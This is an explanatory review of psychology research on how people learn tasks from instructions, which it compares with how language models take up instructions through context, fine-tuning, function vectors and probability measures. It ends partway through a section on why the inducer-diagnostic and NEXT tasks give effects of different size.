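# What research on human instruction-based learning implies for how language models take up instructions

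## Learning from instructions in people and in language models

Instruction-based learning, also called rapid instructed task learning, is learning a new task from a description, before any practice. For example, people told "if you see an X, press the left key; if you see a Y, press the right key" usually get the very first trial right. Nearly every psychology experiment relies on this ability, since participants have to learn what to do from a few sentences on a screen. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also carry out tasks that a user has only described. Experiments on people can help show whether these models take up instructions in anything like the way people do, because the experiments measure each part of instruction following separately.

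### Being told and finding out

Monkeys cannot be told such a mapping, so they need many trials to learn it. In *Neural Activity in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex during Associative Learning*, Asaad, Rainer and Miller (1998) taught two monkeys rules of the form "object A, look right; object B, look left". Each day the monkeys saw two unfamiliar objects and had to work out from rewards which eye movement went with each. Early in a session they needed 10 to 15 trials to get seven out of seven choices right. The experimenters then swapped the pairing without warning, and accuracy dropped from about 85% to about 15% because the monkeys kept applying the old rule. Later in the session, after several swaps, they needed 25 to 30 trials to reach the same standard.

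*Rapid instructed task learning* (Cole, Laurent and Stocco, 2012) compares how quickly people and macaques learn tasks. People in two instruction experiments were 90% accurate on the first trial. Macaques in a similar experiment took 20 trials to reach that accuracy, after months of training on the general format of the task.

This comparison between people and monkeys changes two things at once, the species and whether anyone explained the rule. Goudar, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing rapid rule-learning strategies in humans and monkeys*, explained the rule to neither species. People and well-trained monkeys had to infer a changing rule from feedback, and the monkeys were three times slower, so some of the gap has nothing to do with instruction. Fregni, Wolfensteller and Ruge (2024), in *Initial learning in the brain*, compared different ways of learning in people. Their 80 participants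 learned which of four fingers went with each of four drawings by instruction, by trial and error, or by watching responses that the screen then marked as right or wrong. Instruction spared them wrong guesses while learning. Afterwards, when everyone had learned the rules and had to respond without feedback, they were somewhat faster on instructed rules than on the others. They were also more accurate on instructed rules than on observed ones, but not reliably more accurate than on rules they had learned by trial and error.

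*Instructing somebody else to act* repeats the common claim that only humans can learn new behaviour instantly from words. Cole and colleagues report a possible exception in Kanzi, a bonobo who understood dozens of English words and carried out requests such as "Put your ball on the pine needles" with 74% accuracy, about the level of a child of two and a half.

In *Toward a Unified Framework for Research on Instructions and other Messages*, De Houwer, Hughes and Brass define an instruction as a symbolic message that describes what one should do in a given situation. It usually consists of words but can also be a picture or a gesture. The simplest kind conveys a stimulus-response rule, such as "if you see X, press left". To perform the task, a person also needs other things, such as a goal and a sense of what on the screen to attend to. Psychologists call the rule and these other elements,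 held ready for one task, a task set. They disagree about its exact contents, as *Evidence for a multicomponent hierarchical representation of dual tasks* notes, but generally include the relevant stimuli, the possible responses and the rules that connect them.

Task sets can be much more abstract than "X, left". In one experiment that Cole and colleagues describe, participants saw two words and had to press with the left index finger if the answer to "is it sweet?" was the same for both. The researchers built 64 such tasks by recombining 12 elementary rules. They needed many tasks to study first trials, because each task is new to a participant only once.

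A person can hold a rule in two forms. A declarative representation lets the person state or recognise the rule. A procedural representation can drive action directly, so that seeing an X triggers a left press without the person having to consult the stated rule. Frischkorn, Courage and colleagues (2026), in *Bindings for Action*, describe the procedural form as a set of if-then rules and compare responding from it to a "prepared reflex". Turning the declarative form into the procedural one is called implementation. It can fail, so that a person knows the rule but does not follow it. It can also work too well, so that the rule triggers responses in situations where it does not apply.

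### How an instruction reaches a language model

A language model receives its instruction as text. Its context is all the text before the next word it has to produce, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest request. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's numbers, in proportions that the model computes afresh for every text. In the prompt "If the word is a colour, answer left. Word: green. Answer:", attention can carry information from "colour", "left" and "green" to the end of the prompt, where the answer has to come. The numbers computed during this processing are the model's internal activations.

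After the last layer the model has a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and it converts the scores into probabilities:

p(w | context) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here *w* is one candidate token, and the sum runs over all of them. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats.

None of this changes the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers. So when a model follows a rule that first appears in its context, the rule must be acting through the activations, and its influence ends when the text is removed. Temporary and lasting changes are not so cleanly divided in people. In Frischkorn and colleagues' account of human memory, whenever a person responds, fast, temporary links between stimulus and response form alongside slower, lasting ones.

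A model trained only to predict text may not carry out a request. Given "Translate into French: the cat is asleep", it might continue with another sentence to translate, as an exercise sheet would. Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, similarly describes early models such as GPT-3 as able to pick up a task from a few examples but unable to follow arbitrary instructions. Developers addressed this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on many pairs of instructions and good responses, from translation to arithmetic. They often adjust the model again using human feedback. The tuned model can then handle tasks that were absent from the tuning data, sometimes as well as larger models without such tuning. Kumar argues that evolution gave people a comparable bias towards following instructions, and regards instruction tuning as its machine analogue. The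 tuning changes the model's weights so that it is generally disposed to treat text as a task, but the particular task still comes from the context.

### In the context or in the weights

A developer can also train a model on the text of an instruction, which changes the model's weights, and later ask for the task without showing the text again. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Programming by Backprop*. Most of their instructions were short computer programs, invented for the purpose, that turn one whole number into another through a series of arithmetic steps. The models had to give a program's output for some input without seeing the program.

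Training on the text of those programs alone achieved next to nothing, and the mathematics of training makes this less surprising than it sounds. Call the instruction *s* and the phrase that refers to it *c*. Training on the text reduces

−log p(s | c)

which is small when the model finds the wording of the instruction probable. Carrying out the instruction on an input *x*, with correct answer *y*, depends on a different quantity:

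−log p(y | c, x)

The second quantity need not fall when the first does, because a model can learn to recite a program without being able to run it.

Models did learn to run programs when trained in two stages. Cook and colleagues first trained them on 100 programs together with worked examples of running them, and then on the bare text of 100 other programs. Qwen3-14B, an open model from 2025, went from zero to 37% correct on the second set. A single program text was as effective as up to 100 worked examples. Descriptions in ordinary English worked less well than code, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Still, the models ran programs less reliably when relying on what training had stored in their weights than when the program was in their context.

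Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found a similar advantage for the context when the material was mostly factual. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same texts either in its context or as further training data. After training on sentences that put a fictional celebrity's name before the description, the model almost never chose the right name when given only the description. With the sentences in its context, it was nearly perfect. Preliminary tests with an invented procedure for transforming formulas also favored the context. But the context brought hardly any gain on questions about a category for which the material contained a single fact. And in many tests, training matched or beat the context once the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn in context.

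These models are much less capable than the leading systems of late 2026, so the percentages may not carry over, but the distinction between the two routes does not depend on them. Human instruction experiments, in which a person learns a rule and acts on it moments later, resemble the context route much more closely than the training route. Cook and colleagues borrow the words "declarative" and "procedural", but they use them to distinguish what a model can recite from what it can execute. This does not show that models have the two memory formats that psychologists infer in people.

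### Measuring without reaction times

Much of the human evidence consists of reaction times. When two rules require different key presses, people tend to respond more slowly, even when they respond correctly, and psychologists treat the delay as evidence of the conflict. A standard language model provides no equivalent measure because it runs each token through the same layers whether the choice is easy or hard. Its response time depends on the hardware, the server load and the amount of text.

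Researchers count errors or measure the compliance rate, the share of a model's responses that satisfy a given instruction. Compliance rates suit requests such as "answer in under fifty words", which many different responses would satisfy. Both measures are coarse because they miss conflicts too weak to change the response.

The probabilities behind the response are more sensitive. Suppose that the current instruction calls for "left", and that the model gives "left" a probability of 0.90 and "right" 0.10. In natural logarithms the difference is

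ln 0.90 − ln 0.10 = 2.20

Now add to the context an older rule that calls for "right", and suppose that the probabilities shift to 0.60 and 0.40:

ln 0.60 − ln 0.40 = 0.41

If the software always picks the likelier word, it answers "left" with or without the older rule, and its error rate is zero in both cases. The log-probability difference has still fallen by 1.79, which means the odds in favour of "left" have dropped from 9:1 to 1.5:1.

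This gap may be a model's closest equivalent to a reaction time. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites research on logical reasoning in which the gap between a model's top two answers was larger on items that people answered faster. Still, a fall of 1.79 does not convert into milliseconds. Researchers also need access to the probabilities, which companies do not always give. They also have to take care when answers differ in length, because log-probabilities add up over tokens and a longer answer tends to score lower just because it is longer.

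Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the number of tokens they produce might seem to measure effort as reaction time does in people. The evidence is mixed. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B used more tokens on the problems that took people longer, even after a correction for problem length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a comparison on invented words, found no general correspondence, though one model, o4-mini, showed a positive link. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) treats the token count as only a coarse proxy for computation. Reasoning token counts therefore need more support than human reaction times before researchers interpret them as a sign of effort.

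### Three grades of counterpart

Suppose a language model makes more errors when two rules in its context call for different responses than when they call for the same one. Psychologists call this pattern in people a congruency effect. Whether the model's pattern counts as a counterpart depends on how closely it must match the human one. The weakest standard is a match in direction, which requires only that conflict make both people and the model perform worse. A match in conditions requires that the circumstances that strengthen or weaken the human effect do the same to the model's. A match in cause requires that the same kind of process produce both effects.

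Matching the direction of a human effect is weak evidence that a model works as people do. An effect can only go up or down, so a model with nothing in common with people would often match by chance. Hard tasks are also hard for many kinds of system. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* argues that correlations with human response times do not establish a shared algorithm, and that systems that differ internally can allocate effort similarly if each adapts to the structure of the task. When rules conflict, a program could show a congruency effect without holding any rule, merely by favouring words from its recent context. Such a program would be more likely to answer "right" after any text containing "press right".

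Comparing conditions can help identify a program that copies recent words. If the human effect disappeared when people expected only to recall the older rule and never to act on it, such a program would still show the effect, because the words "press right" are on the screen either way. If a model's effect also disappeared in that condition, copying could not be the whole explanation.

Even then, the cause may differ. To establish it, researchers have to interfere with the suspected process and see whether the effect changes as predicted. They can alter a model's activations directly, but in people they have to rely on blunter means, such as a second task that occupies memory, or on the effects of brain damage. Since one system is a brain and the other a program, "the same cause" has to mean that one explanation holds for both, not that they share the same machinery. One such explanation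 would be that a rule in a form ready for action triggers its response before anything checks whether the rule applies.

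## From a stated rule to a rule that can be acted on

Suppose a person reads "if you see a helicopter, press with your right index finger", and a few seconds later a helicopter appears on the screen. Brass, Liefooghe and colleagues (2017), in *Following new task instructions*, divide this process into three phases. In the instruction phase, the person turns the wording into a task model, a structured representation of the relevant rules. The person could now recite the rule but is not yet ready to press the key. In the implementation phase, parts of the task model become highly accessible and can guide behaviour. In the application phase, the helicopter appears and the person presses the key.

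*Following new task instructions* reviews behavioural and imaging work and concludes that understanding the words is not enough, because people also have to transform them into a procedural format. This implementation phase needs evidence, since a simpler explanation is that people keep the sentence in mind and consult it when the picture appears. Goal neglect, in which someone can state a rule but still fails to act on it, is one reason to believe the phase exists, but momentary inattention might also cause such a lapse. Better evidence comes from observing people as they prepare and from their first few responses.

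### Memorising a rule and preparing to use it

The most direct test gives people the same rules either to carry out or only to remember. Psychologists have compared the two conditions using congruency effects. They have also used brain imaging, which can detect a difference before people see a picture they must respond to. Fregni and colleagues describe an earlier imaging experiment of this kind. While the instructions were on the screen, the researchers could tell from activity in frontal and parietal regions which rules a person was reading, whether the person was going to carry them out or only remember them. During the delay that followed, they could identify the rules only when the person was going to carry them out. The more clearly activity in visual regions reflected the rules during that delay, the faster people later responded.

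The people who only had to recall the rules must still have had them in memory during the delay, even though the researchers could not find the rules in the scans. This suggests that the rules were in a less active form, or in one that this kind of scan detects poorly.

González-García, Formica and colleagues (2020), in *Frontoparietal action-oriented codes support novel instruction implementation*, tried to measure both formats in the same person at the same moment. On each trial, participants saw four new rules for five seconds, each pairing a picture with a finger. An arrow then usually showed which two of the four still mattered. About two seconds later, on average, one of the pictures appeared and participants pressed a key. Each rule appeared on only one trial, so participants could not rely on practice.

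The researchers ran two more tasks in the scanner to find out what form the selected rules took during preparation. In both tasks, people first read two rules. In one, they then carried out one of the rules. In the other, they judged whether a picture and a finger shown together matched what they had read, so they had no response to prepare. Brain activity in the first task provided a "procedural" template for each type of rule, such as animals paired with index fingers, and activity in the second provided a "declarative" template. The researchers then compared activity after the arrow with each template, counting only the similarity that the other template could not explain. This removed whatever the two tasks had in common, such as general alertness.

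Usable data for this analysis came from 26 people. Activity in frontal and parietal regions resembled the procedural template for the selected rules more than the templates for rules that the person had just discarded or had not seen on that trial. Parietal activity also resembled the declarative template for the selected rules, while motor cortex showed only the procedural pattern. So people preparing to act seem to keep the stated version of a rule and add an action-ready version, which is not quite what "transforming" a rule suggests. The strength of the procedural pattern also predicted how well people then performed.

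The templates are a weak point. The task behind the procedural template was much like the main task. It was also the easier of the two, with errors on 15% of trials compared with 25%, so González-García and colleagues did not compare the strength of the two patterns. Even so, "procedural" here means roughly "like the activity of someone who is about to press a key", which tells us little about how the brain encodes the rule.

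Formica, González-García and colleagues (2022), in *Theta-Phase Connectivity between Medial Prefrontal and Posterior Areas Underlies Novel Instructions Implementation*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 30 people who were preparing either to carry out rules or to check them. People took 708 milliseconds on average to respond when carrying out rules and 1,217 when checking them. Much of this gap probably comes from extra work in the checking task, where people had to compare a picture and a digit with memory and then find a tick or a cross, whose positions changed from trial to trial.

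The activity before the picture appeared is more informative. Theta oscillations (3 to 7 cycles per second) in the medial prefrontal cortex were stronger when people were preparing to act, and more closely synchronised with activity in motor and visual areas. A marker of spatial attention did not differ between the tasks, so where people directed their attention is unlikely to explain these differences.

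Some of the more specific predictions failed. If preparation readies a particular hand, the extra synchronisation should be greatest on the side of the brain that controls that hand, but it was not. A separate marker of hand preparation over motor cortex was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The oscillations fit the idea of an implementation phase, but in the researchers' analysis theta power accounted for only about 0.66 milliseconds of a speed advantage of roughly half a second.

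Fregni and colleagues' own experiment found a clearer result in motor cortex, where activity carried information about individual rules while participants were only looking at the instructions and not pressing anything. Each picture in a block was assigned its own finger, so this activity may reflect the finger rather than the whole rule. Even that would suggest that participants were preparing to act, since remembering a sentence does not require preparing a finger movement.

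### The first response and the ones after it

If a rule is not quite ready when the first picture arrives, the first response should be slower or less accurate. Monsell and Graham (2021), in *Role of verbal working memory in rapid procedural acquisition*, cite an experiment by Ruge and Wolfensteller that found a small effect of this kind. People had ten seconds to learn four rules. Their first response to each picture took about 610 milliseconds, with 6% errors. Within another three or four responses, they had settled at about 575 milliseconds and 3%.

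In *Structure and implementation of novel task rules*, Verbruggen, McLaren and colleagues found a similar effect in children aged 4 to 11 and in older teenagers. Participants were slower and less accurate on their first response than on their second, and the difference in speed was larger for younger children. The researchers attributed this to switching tasks, because in most rounds participants did something else with the same pictures between reading the rules and applying them. That explanation does not fit Ruge and Wolfensteller's experiment, where people went straight from the instructions to the task.

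People get faster as they repeat a newly instructed rule, and practice with the words and key presses cannot be the whole explanation. *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials* (Ruge, Schäfer and colleagues, 2019) compared two kinds of blocks. In some, people had to memorise which word went with which response. In others, a marker on the screen showed the correct response every time, so they had nothing to remember. People sped up more over repetitions when they had to rely on memory.

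Ruge and colleagues also found that part of the prefrontal cortex carried patterns specific to single rules from the first response onwards. These patterns did not reliably change over the next few responses, even though people got faster, but coordination between this region and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, increased. So people seem to have learned the rule by the first response, and may then get better at turning it into action. When people learned ten rules instead of four, they made more errors, yet the rule-specific patterns were no weaker, which suggests that the errors did not come from a faded memory of the rules.

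Monsell and Graham tested when people stop relying on the words. Similar-sounding words are harder to hold in verbal memory. If people find the right key by silently consulting a list of picture names, they should do worse with a list such as "ring, witch, wing, spring, king, kilt" than with a list of dissimilar names. Once the picture of a ring triggers the key press directly, the sound of its name should no longer matter.

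In the main test, 48 people each learned 12 sets of six rules that linked six pictures to six keys. Similar names raised the error rate over the first four encounters with each picture, but the effect was no longer reliable after that. Over the same encounters, each later position in the list, which was one step along the row of keys, added about 1.9 percentage points to the error rate and 11.6 milliseconds to response times. People may have been running through the list from the beginning to find the right position. Over the last four encounters, these increases fell to 0.2 points and 1.6 milliseconds.

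Another 36 people received no instructions and had to discover the keys by trial and error. Similar names caused them extra errors over about the first 12 encounters. Monsell and Graham infer that being told the rules saves roughly eight encounters per picture, and that much of the change in format must therefore happen before the first key press.

To see how long the result lasts, they ran a further experiment in which some pictures came back later in the session with a different key, after one to nine other tasks. The experimenters had told the 24 participants to forget the old rules. Even so, after practising an old rule only four times, participants made 2.1 percentage points more errors on its picture than on new pictures and took 27 milliseconds longer. This interference had almost gone by the second half of the later tasks, but it persisted for rules with at least 16 rounds of practice.

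When similar names stop causing errors, people have stopped using the sounds of the words, but they may not have switched to a procedural rule. They may remember the rules visually, which would be just as declarative as remembering them verbally. In a preliminary experiment with four pictures per set, similar names made no difference even at the start, perhaps because people could remember what the pictures looked like. Monsell and Graham reply that people would have used a non-verbal memory from the beginning if it worked better than words. The later interference is also hard to explain as a leftover in short-term memory. But participants in that experiment had practised every rule at least four times, so its results don't establish what the instruction did alone.

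It is also unclear how many rules people can make ready at once. Formica, González-García and Brass (2020), in *The effects of declaratively maintaining and proactively proceduralizing novel stimulus-response mappings*, had people memorise two or four rules. A cue then indicated which one or two to prepare for use, and a separate test checked memory for the full set. People who had more rules to remember were worse at carrying out the prepared ones, but preparing two rules instead of one did not harm their memory for the full set. People seem to first use their attention to keep all the rules in mind, then use whatever attention remains to make a rule ready.

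Formica and colleagues also cite an unpublished experiment in which four instructed rules produced no automatic effect, although smaller sets do produce one. Yet Monsell and Graham's participants seem to have had six rules mostly ready in 16 seconds or less. The two findings may be compatible, since a rule could be ready enough to help in its own task without being strong enough to intrude on a different one. Readiness would then be a matter of degree, and the three-phase account would need a threshold for how much is enough.

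### A network with fast and slow learning

Anyone building a computational model has to define what "ready" means. Monsell and Graham briefly describe a model in which Ramamoorthy and Verguts assume two kinds of learning. The prefrontal cortex quickly learns abstract verbal rules, which are slow to execute. The basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, take longer to learn direct links from stimulus to response, but those links are fast to execute.

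Frischkorn and colleagues describe another network, by Oberauer and colleagues, in more detail. One module stores the task sets the network has learned. When a cue indicates the current task, the network retrieves the matching set and loads it into a second module as a table of connection strengths between stimuli and responses. A stimulus then activates responses through this table, and the network selects the most strongly activated one without having to look the rule up again.

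During and after each response, the network adjusts its connections by what modellers call the delta rule:

Δw = η (t − o) x

Here *w* is the strength of a connection, *x* is the activation of the stimulus, *t* is the target output, *o* is the network's output, and *η* is the learning rate. The table learns at a high rate, alongside a long-term store of associations that learns at a low rate.

Suppose the two rates are 0.8 and 0.05, both connections start at zero, and *x* and *t* are 1. After one response, the fast connection is at 0.80 and the slow one at 0.05. After four responses they are at 0.998 and 0.19, and after 32 the slow one has reached 0.81. These rates are invented for illustration, but they show how such a network could produce something like Monsell and Graham's results. It would respond fluently within a few trials, and later in the session it would show interference that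 grew with the amount of practice.

The network never completely overwrites the old table when it switches tasks, so remnants of earlier rules interfere with the current one. Its main limitation here is that it selects among task sets it has already learned. Frischkorn and colleagues describe no mechanism for building a task set from a sentence, which instruction following requires.

### How researchers extract a function vector

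Language models read sentences, but it is less clear whether they have anything like the table. A table for a new rule would have to be in their activations, not in their weights. One candidate is the function vector, a pattern of internal activity that makes a model perform a task when researchers add it to the model's processing. Todd and colleagues (2024) introduced function vectors for tasks that a model infers from examples, and *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended them to instructions.

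A user can convey a task, such as naming capital cities, with examples ("Japan: Tokyo. Chile: Santiago. Egypt:") or with an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city. Egypt:"). To extract a vector, the researchers look at the model's attention heads. Each layer has many heads that run in parallel, and each head gathers its own mix of information from earlier tokens.

The researchers first collect *N* prompts for the task that the model answers correctly. For head *j* in layer *l*, they record the output *a* at the last token of each prompt *p* and take the average:

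ā_lj = (1/N) Σ_i a_lj(p_i)

Averaging blurs what is particular to Egypt or Chile and keeps what the prompts have in common, which is mainly the task.

Next they need prompts that do not convey the task. In the version with examples, they shuffle the answers, so that Japan might go with Santiago. In the version with instructions, they replace the instruction with tokens sampled from the model, with a passage of ordinary text, or with an instruction for another task. They run the model on one of these uninformative prompts, p̃, and replace the output of a single head with that head's average. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer *y*:

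score = P(y | p̃, head replaced) − P(y | p̃)

If the probability of "Cairo" rises from 0.02 to 0.07, for example, the head scores 0.05 on that prompt.

The researchers average the scores over prompts and tasks and keep the 20 heads that score highest. The function vector for task *t* is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

v_t = Σ ā_lj (over the 20 heads)

For the test, they give the model "Egypt" without any instruction and add the vector to its activations about a third of the way through the layers. If the vector carries the task, the model should answer "Cairo".

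Vectors derived from instructions often improve a model's accuracy. Davidson and colleagues tested them on about 50 fairly simple tasks, concentrating on Llama models from 2024 with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the best models, the vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. They worked much better in models that had gone through instruction tuning and related training than in base models, which have only learned to predict text.

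Instructions and examples relied mostly on different heads. Of the 20 heads selected for each, 7 were the same in the 3-billion-parameter models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter models. That is still more overlap than chance would produce, since two random picks of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. The heads for instructions also had lower scores, which suggests that the model spreads the interpretation of an instruction over more heads.

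Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, which may help explain why prompts with both an instruction and examples often work well. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes simply from adding a larger vector.

### Stated and executable rules in a model

The function vector resembles a procedural representation in that it produces the behaviour without any instruction in the context. Researchers can also insert it into a model to test its effect. In that respect the evidence is stronger than the brain imaging, because González-García and colleagues could only observe procedural patterns in people's brains.

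The claim about humans, though, is that a rule has two formats, one that can be stated and one that can be acted on. Davidson and colleagues' experiments do not test for a separate stated format. They compare instructions with examples, which are two ways of conveying a task, and the vectors from both make the model act. To establish a separate stated format, researchers would have to show that a model can lose either the ability to state a rule or the ability to act on it while keeping the other. They might, for instance, disable certain heads and find that the model no longer names capitals on request but can still repeat the request.

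The two studies also took their measurements at different times. Davidson and colleagues recorded the heads at the last token of the prompt, after the model had read "Egypt", which is the application phase in the three-phase account. González-García and colleagues measured activity before the picture appeared, so they could test whether people had prepared the rule in advance. Researchers could test the same thing in a model, because later words don't affect how it processes the words of an instruction, but Davidson and colleagues' method doesn't test this.

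The tasks differ too. Egypt and Cairo appear together many times in a model's training data, so the vector may only select a mapping that is already in the weights. "Helicopter, right index finger" is arbitrary, and the participants had to learn it from the instruction. The function vector therefore resembles implementation only in that each is an internal state, distinct from the wording, that appears to promote the instructed response. These tests don't show whether the model's state also depends on the conditions that matter in people, such as how many other rules they have to remember.

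### Is reasoning a form of preparation?

People do better when they can prepare, at least when they know what to prepare for. In González-García and colleagues' experiment, participants responded faster and made fewer errors when the arrow showed them which rules mattered. The benefits of extra time alone are less clear. Monsell and Graham gave people 14.5 seconds to take in six rules on half of the tasks and 10 seconds on the rest. With more time, people were slightly more accurate and similar names hurt their performance slightly less, but neither difference reached significance (p = 0.065 and 0.093), and their speed did not change.

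A reasoning model's intermediate steps differ from this kind of preparation because the model normally starts writing them after it has read the whole prompt, including the item it has to respond to. It can use these steps to restate the rule and work out what the rule requires, and each extra token brings another pass through its layers. But it is working on a particular answer, whereas a person waiting for the helicopter is getting ready for whichever picture comes.

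The reasoning also produces something different, since its output is more text that the model has to read like the rest of its context. Writing this text looks more like repeating a rule under one's breath, which Monsell and Graham's participants may have done at first and then stopped.

For a closer comparison, researchers could let a model reason about the rule alone, then show it the item and require an immediate answer. If reasoning works as preparation, it should help more than the same amount of irrelevant text, and it should help most the first time the model applies the rule. A rise in compliance from ordinary reasoning would be weaker evidence, because the model can also use that reasoning to draft an answer, check it against the instruction and correct it.

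### Did evolution tune people to follow instructions?

Kumar draws an analogy between evolution and instruction tuning as sources of the readiness to follow instructions. Kumar argues that natural selection favoured this readiness in people because those who could pick up skills from others had an advantage.

The supporting evidence comes largely from children and animals. Infants seem to take signals such as speech directed at them to mean that someone is teaching them. Children copy pointless steps in an adult's demonstration, while chimpanzees skip them. Dog puppies do better than wolf pups of similar age in tests of following human pointing, which Kumar takes as a sign that selection can produce responsiveness to human signals.

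The evidence supports the part of the analogy about models fairly well. Davidson and colleagues tested OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Vectors derived from instructions worked better after training on example responses, and better again after training on preferences between responses. A final stage of reinforcement learning changed little. In the Llama models, tuning did not seem to alter the attention heads that handle examples, which suggests that it added another way of inferring the task.

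In three base models, a vector taken from the tuned version raised accuracy almost to the level it produced in the tuned version. In the base Llama-3.2 models, it had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. So those three models could already perform many of the tasks once something put them in the right internal state. They lacked a dependable way to reach that state from the written instruction, which is close to the bias that Kumar has in mind.

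The half about people is weaker because none of the evidence from infants, imitation or dogs involves carrying out a new rule from a description. The children who copied pointless steps had seen someone perform them. A dog that follows a pointing hand is not learning a new task, and Kumar concedes that dogs lack the human ability to recombine tasks through language.

Another possible explanation is that upbringing, rather than evolution, is the analogue of instruction tuning, since adults spend years telling children what to do and correcting them. Evolution would then correspond to something earlier, such as the design of the network. Verbruggen and colleagues found that older children apply new rules faster and more accurately than younger ones, but either upbringing or brain maturation could explain that.

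Most of Kumar's predictions are consistent with both explanations. For example, Kumar predicts that the frontal cortex will hold a stable pattern for a rule while a person takes in the instruction, and that this pattern will predict later performance. The imaging studies roughly support this, but they would support it equally if people had learned to follow instructions. Kumar also predicts that disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex during instruction will impair performance on new tasks but not familiar ones, which the rival explanation also allows.

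The more useful prediction is that the bias should appear early in development and be rudimentary or absent in other animals. Kumar's view would gain support if toddlers carried out unfamiliar instructions before they had received much training. Kanzi, a bonobo, carried out simple English requests about as well as a toddler. Kumar treats apes like Kanzi as an intermediate step between monkeys and people, but Kanzi had also spent years among people who talked to him, so it is harder to tell whether his case supports the prediction.

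## How instructed rules act on people when they are not wanted

If reading an instruction can prepare someone to follow a rule, the rule may also affect what they do when it doesn't apply. Someone who expects to press left for the letter X in an upcoming task may already be slower to press right when an X appears in a different task. Psychologists call this an automatic effect of instructions. It doesn't fit a widespread assumption, noted in Meiran, Liefooghe and De Houwer's review *Powerful Instructions*, that automatic behaviour is either built in, like glancing at something that suddenly appears, or the result of long practice, like reading. The person may have read the rule only seconds ago and has never carried it out.

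They argue that a convincing demonstration needs a new rule that the person has not yet carried out, and a sign that the rule affects the person's behavior without their intending it. Most of the evidence comes from two experimental tasks that meet these requirements.

### The inducer-diagnostic task

Liefooghe, Wenke and De Houwer introduced the inducer-diagnostic task in 2012. People learn two rules for a later task (the inducer task), but first they do a different task with the same stimuli and keys (the diagnostic task). Any influence of the rules they have not yet used should show up in the diagnostic task.

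Liefooghe and Verbruggen (2019), in *On the Assimilation of Instructions*, used a version with words. A run might begin with the rules "CART: left; BIKE: right". After the person reads them and presses the space bar, words start to appear in black. For black words, the person has to ignore which word it is and press left for upright letters and right for italics.

Suppose the first black word is BIKE in italics. The print and the waiting rule for BIKE both call for the right key, so the trial is congruent. The next word is CART, also in italics. The print again calls for the right key, but the waiting rule for CART calls for the left one, so this trial is incongruent. After 0, 6, 12 or 18 black words, a green word appears, say CART, and now the person has to apply the waiting rule and press left. That ends the run, and the next one uses new words. Because the green word can come at almost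 any moment, people have a reason to keep the rules ready.

The waiting rules affected how well people handled italicized words like BIKE and CART. In four experiments with 31 to 46 people each, Liefooghe and Verbruggen found that people were 21, 20, 24 and 12 milliseconds slower on incongruent words than on congruent ones, and made one to three percentage points more errors.

Each run also included a word with no key assigned to it, such as BIRD. In the first three experiments, people responded to these neutral words 8 to 12 milliseconds more slowly than to congruent words and 12 to 13 milliseconds faster than to incongruent ones. So the waiting rule seems to help when it agrees with the current task and to hinder when it does not. Liefooghe and Verbruggen point out that the Stroop effect has the same pattern. People name the colour in which a word is printed, and they are slower if the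 word names another colour. But the Stroop effect depends on years of reading, while people had received the rule for CART less than a minute earlier.

One weakness of the design is that someone who judges 18 black words in a row may occasionally slip and respond to CART by the waiting rule. Longman, Liefooghe and Verbruggen (2019) point out in *How Does the (Re)Presentation of Instructions Influence Their Implementation?* that each slip is practice, which could leave an association in long-term memory. The congruency effect would then come partly from having used the rule, not from the instruction alone.

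### The NEXT task

Meiran, Pereg, Kessler, Cole and Braver designed the NEXT task in 2015 to deal with this problem. Between reading the rules and using them, people make no decisions. They only press a key to move to the next screen, and the key is the same throughout the session.

Longman, Pfeuffer and Kiesel (2025), in *Are the automatic effects of instructions modulated by instructed, context-specific strategic control?*, ran a version with letters, numbers and symbols, using each pair in only one run. For example, the instructions might show an X on the left of the screen and a Y on the right, meaning that the person should press the left key for X and the right key for Y. After a "Ready" message, a Y appears inside a thin frame. The thin frame means that the person should just move on, which for this person always means pressing the left key. The rule for Y, which the person does not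 need yet, is to press the right key, so the trial is incompatible. Next, an X appears in a thin frame. The person presses the left key again, which is also the key for X, so this trial is compatible.

After up to three such trials the frame becomes thick, and the person has to apply the rules. The correct response is left for an X and right for a Y. The run ends after these two responses. In some runs the thick frame comes straight away, so people cannot put off preparing.

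While the frame is thin, people can ignore the symbol completely, but they still responded more slowly when its rule called for the other key. On the first trial after the instructions, the 60 people in Longman and colleagues' first experiment responded in 553 milliseconds when the symbol was compatible and 658 when it was incompatible. In two further experiments of 60 people each, the differences were 99 and 91 milliseconds.

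The first trial matters because the person has had no chance to respond to the symbols by mistake or practise on them in any other way. Meiran and colleagues report that the effect was numerically largest on that trial in every NEXT experiment up to the time of their review. If the effect came from practice during the thin-frame trials, it should have grown over them. People may still practise by imagining the key presses while they read the rules, but that would be something they did with an instruction before ever carrying it out.

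### Why the two tasks give effects of different size

The NEXT task yields effects several times as large as those in the inducer-diagnostic task, partly because of how researchers calculate them. Inducer-diagnostic experiments usually average over all the trials of a run, which understates the initial effect if it is strongest at the start, as it is in the NEXT task.

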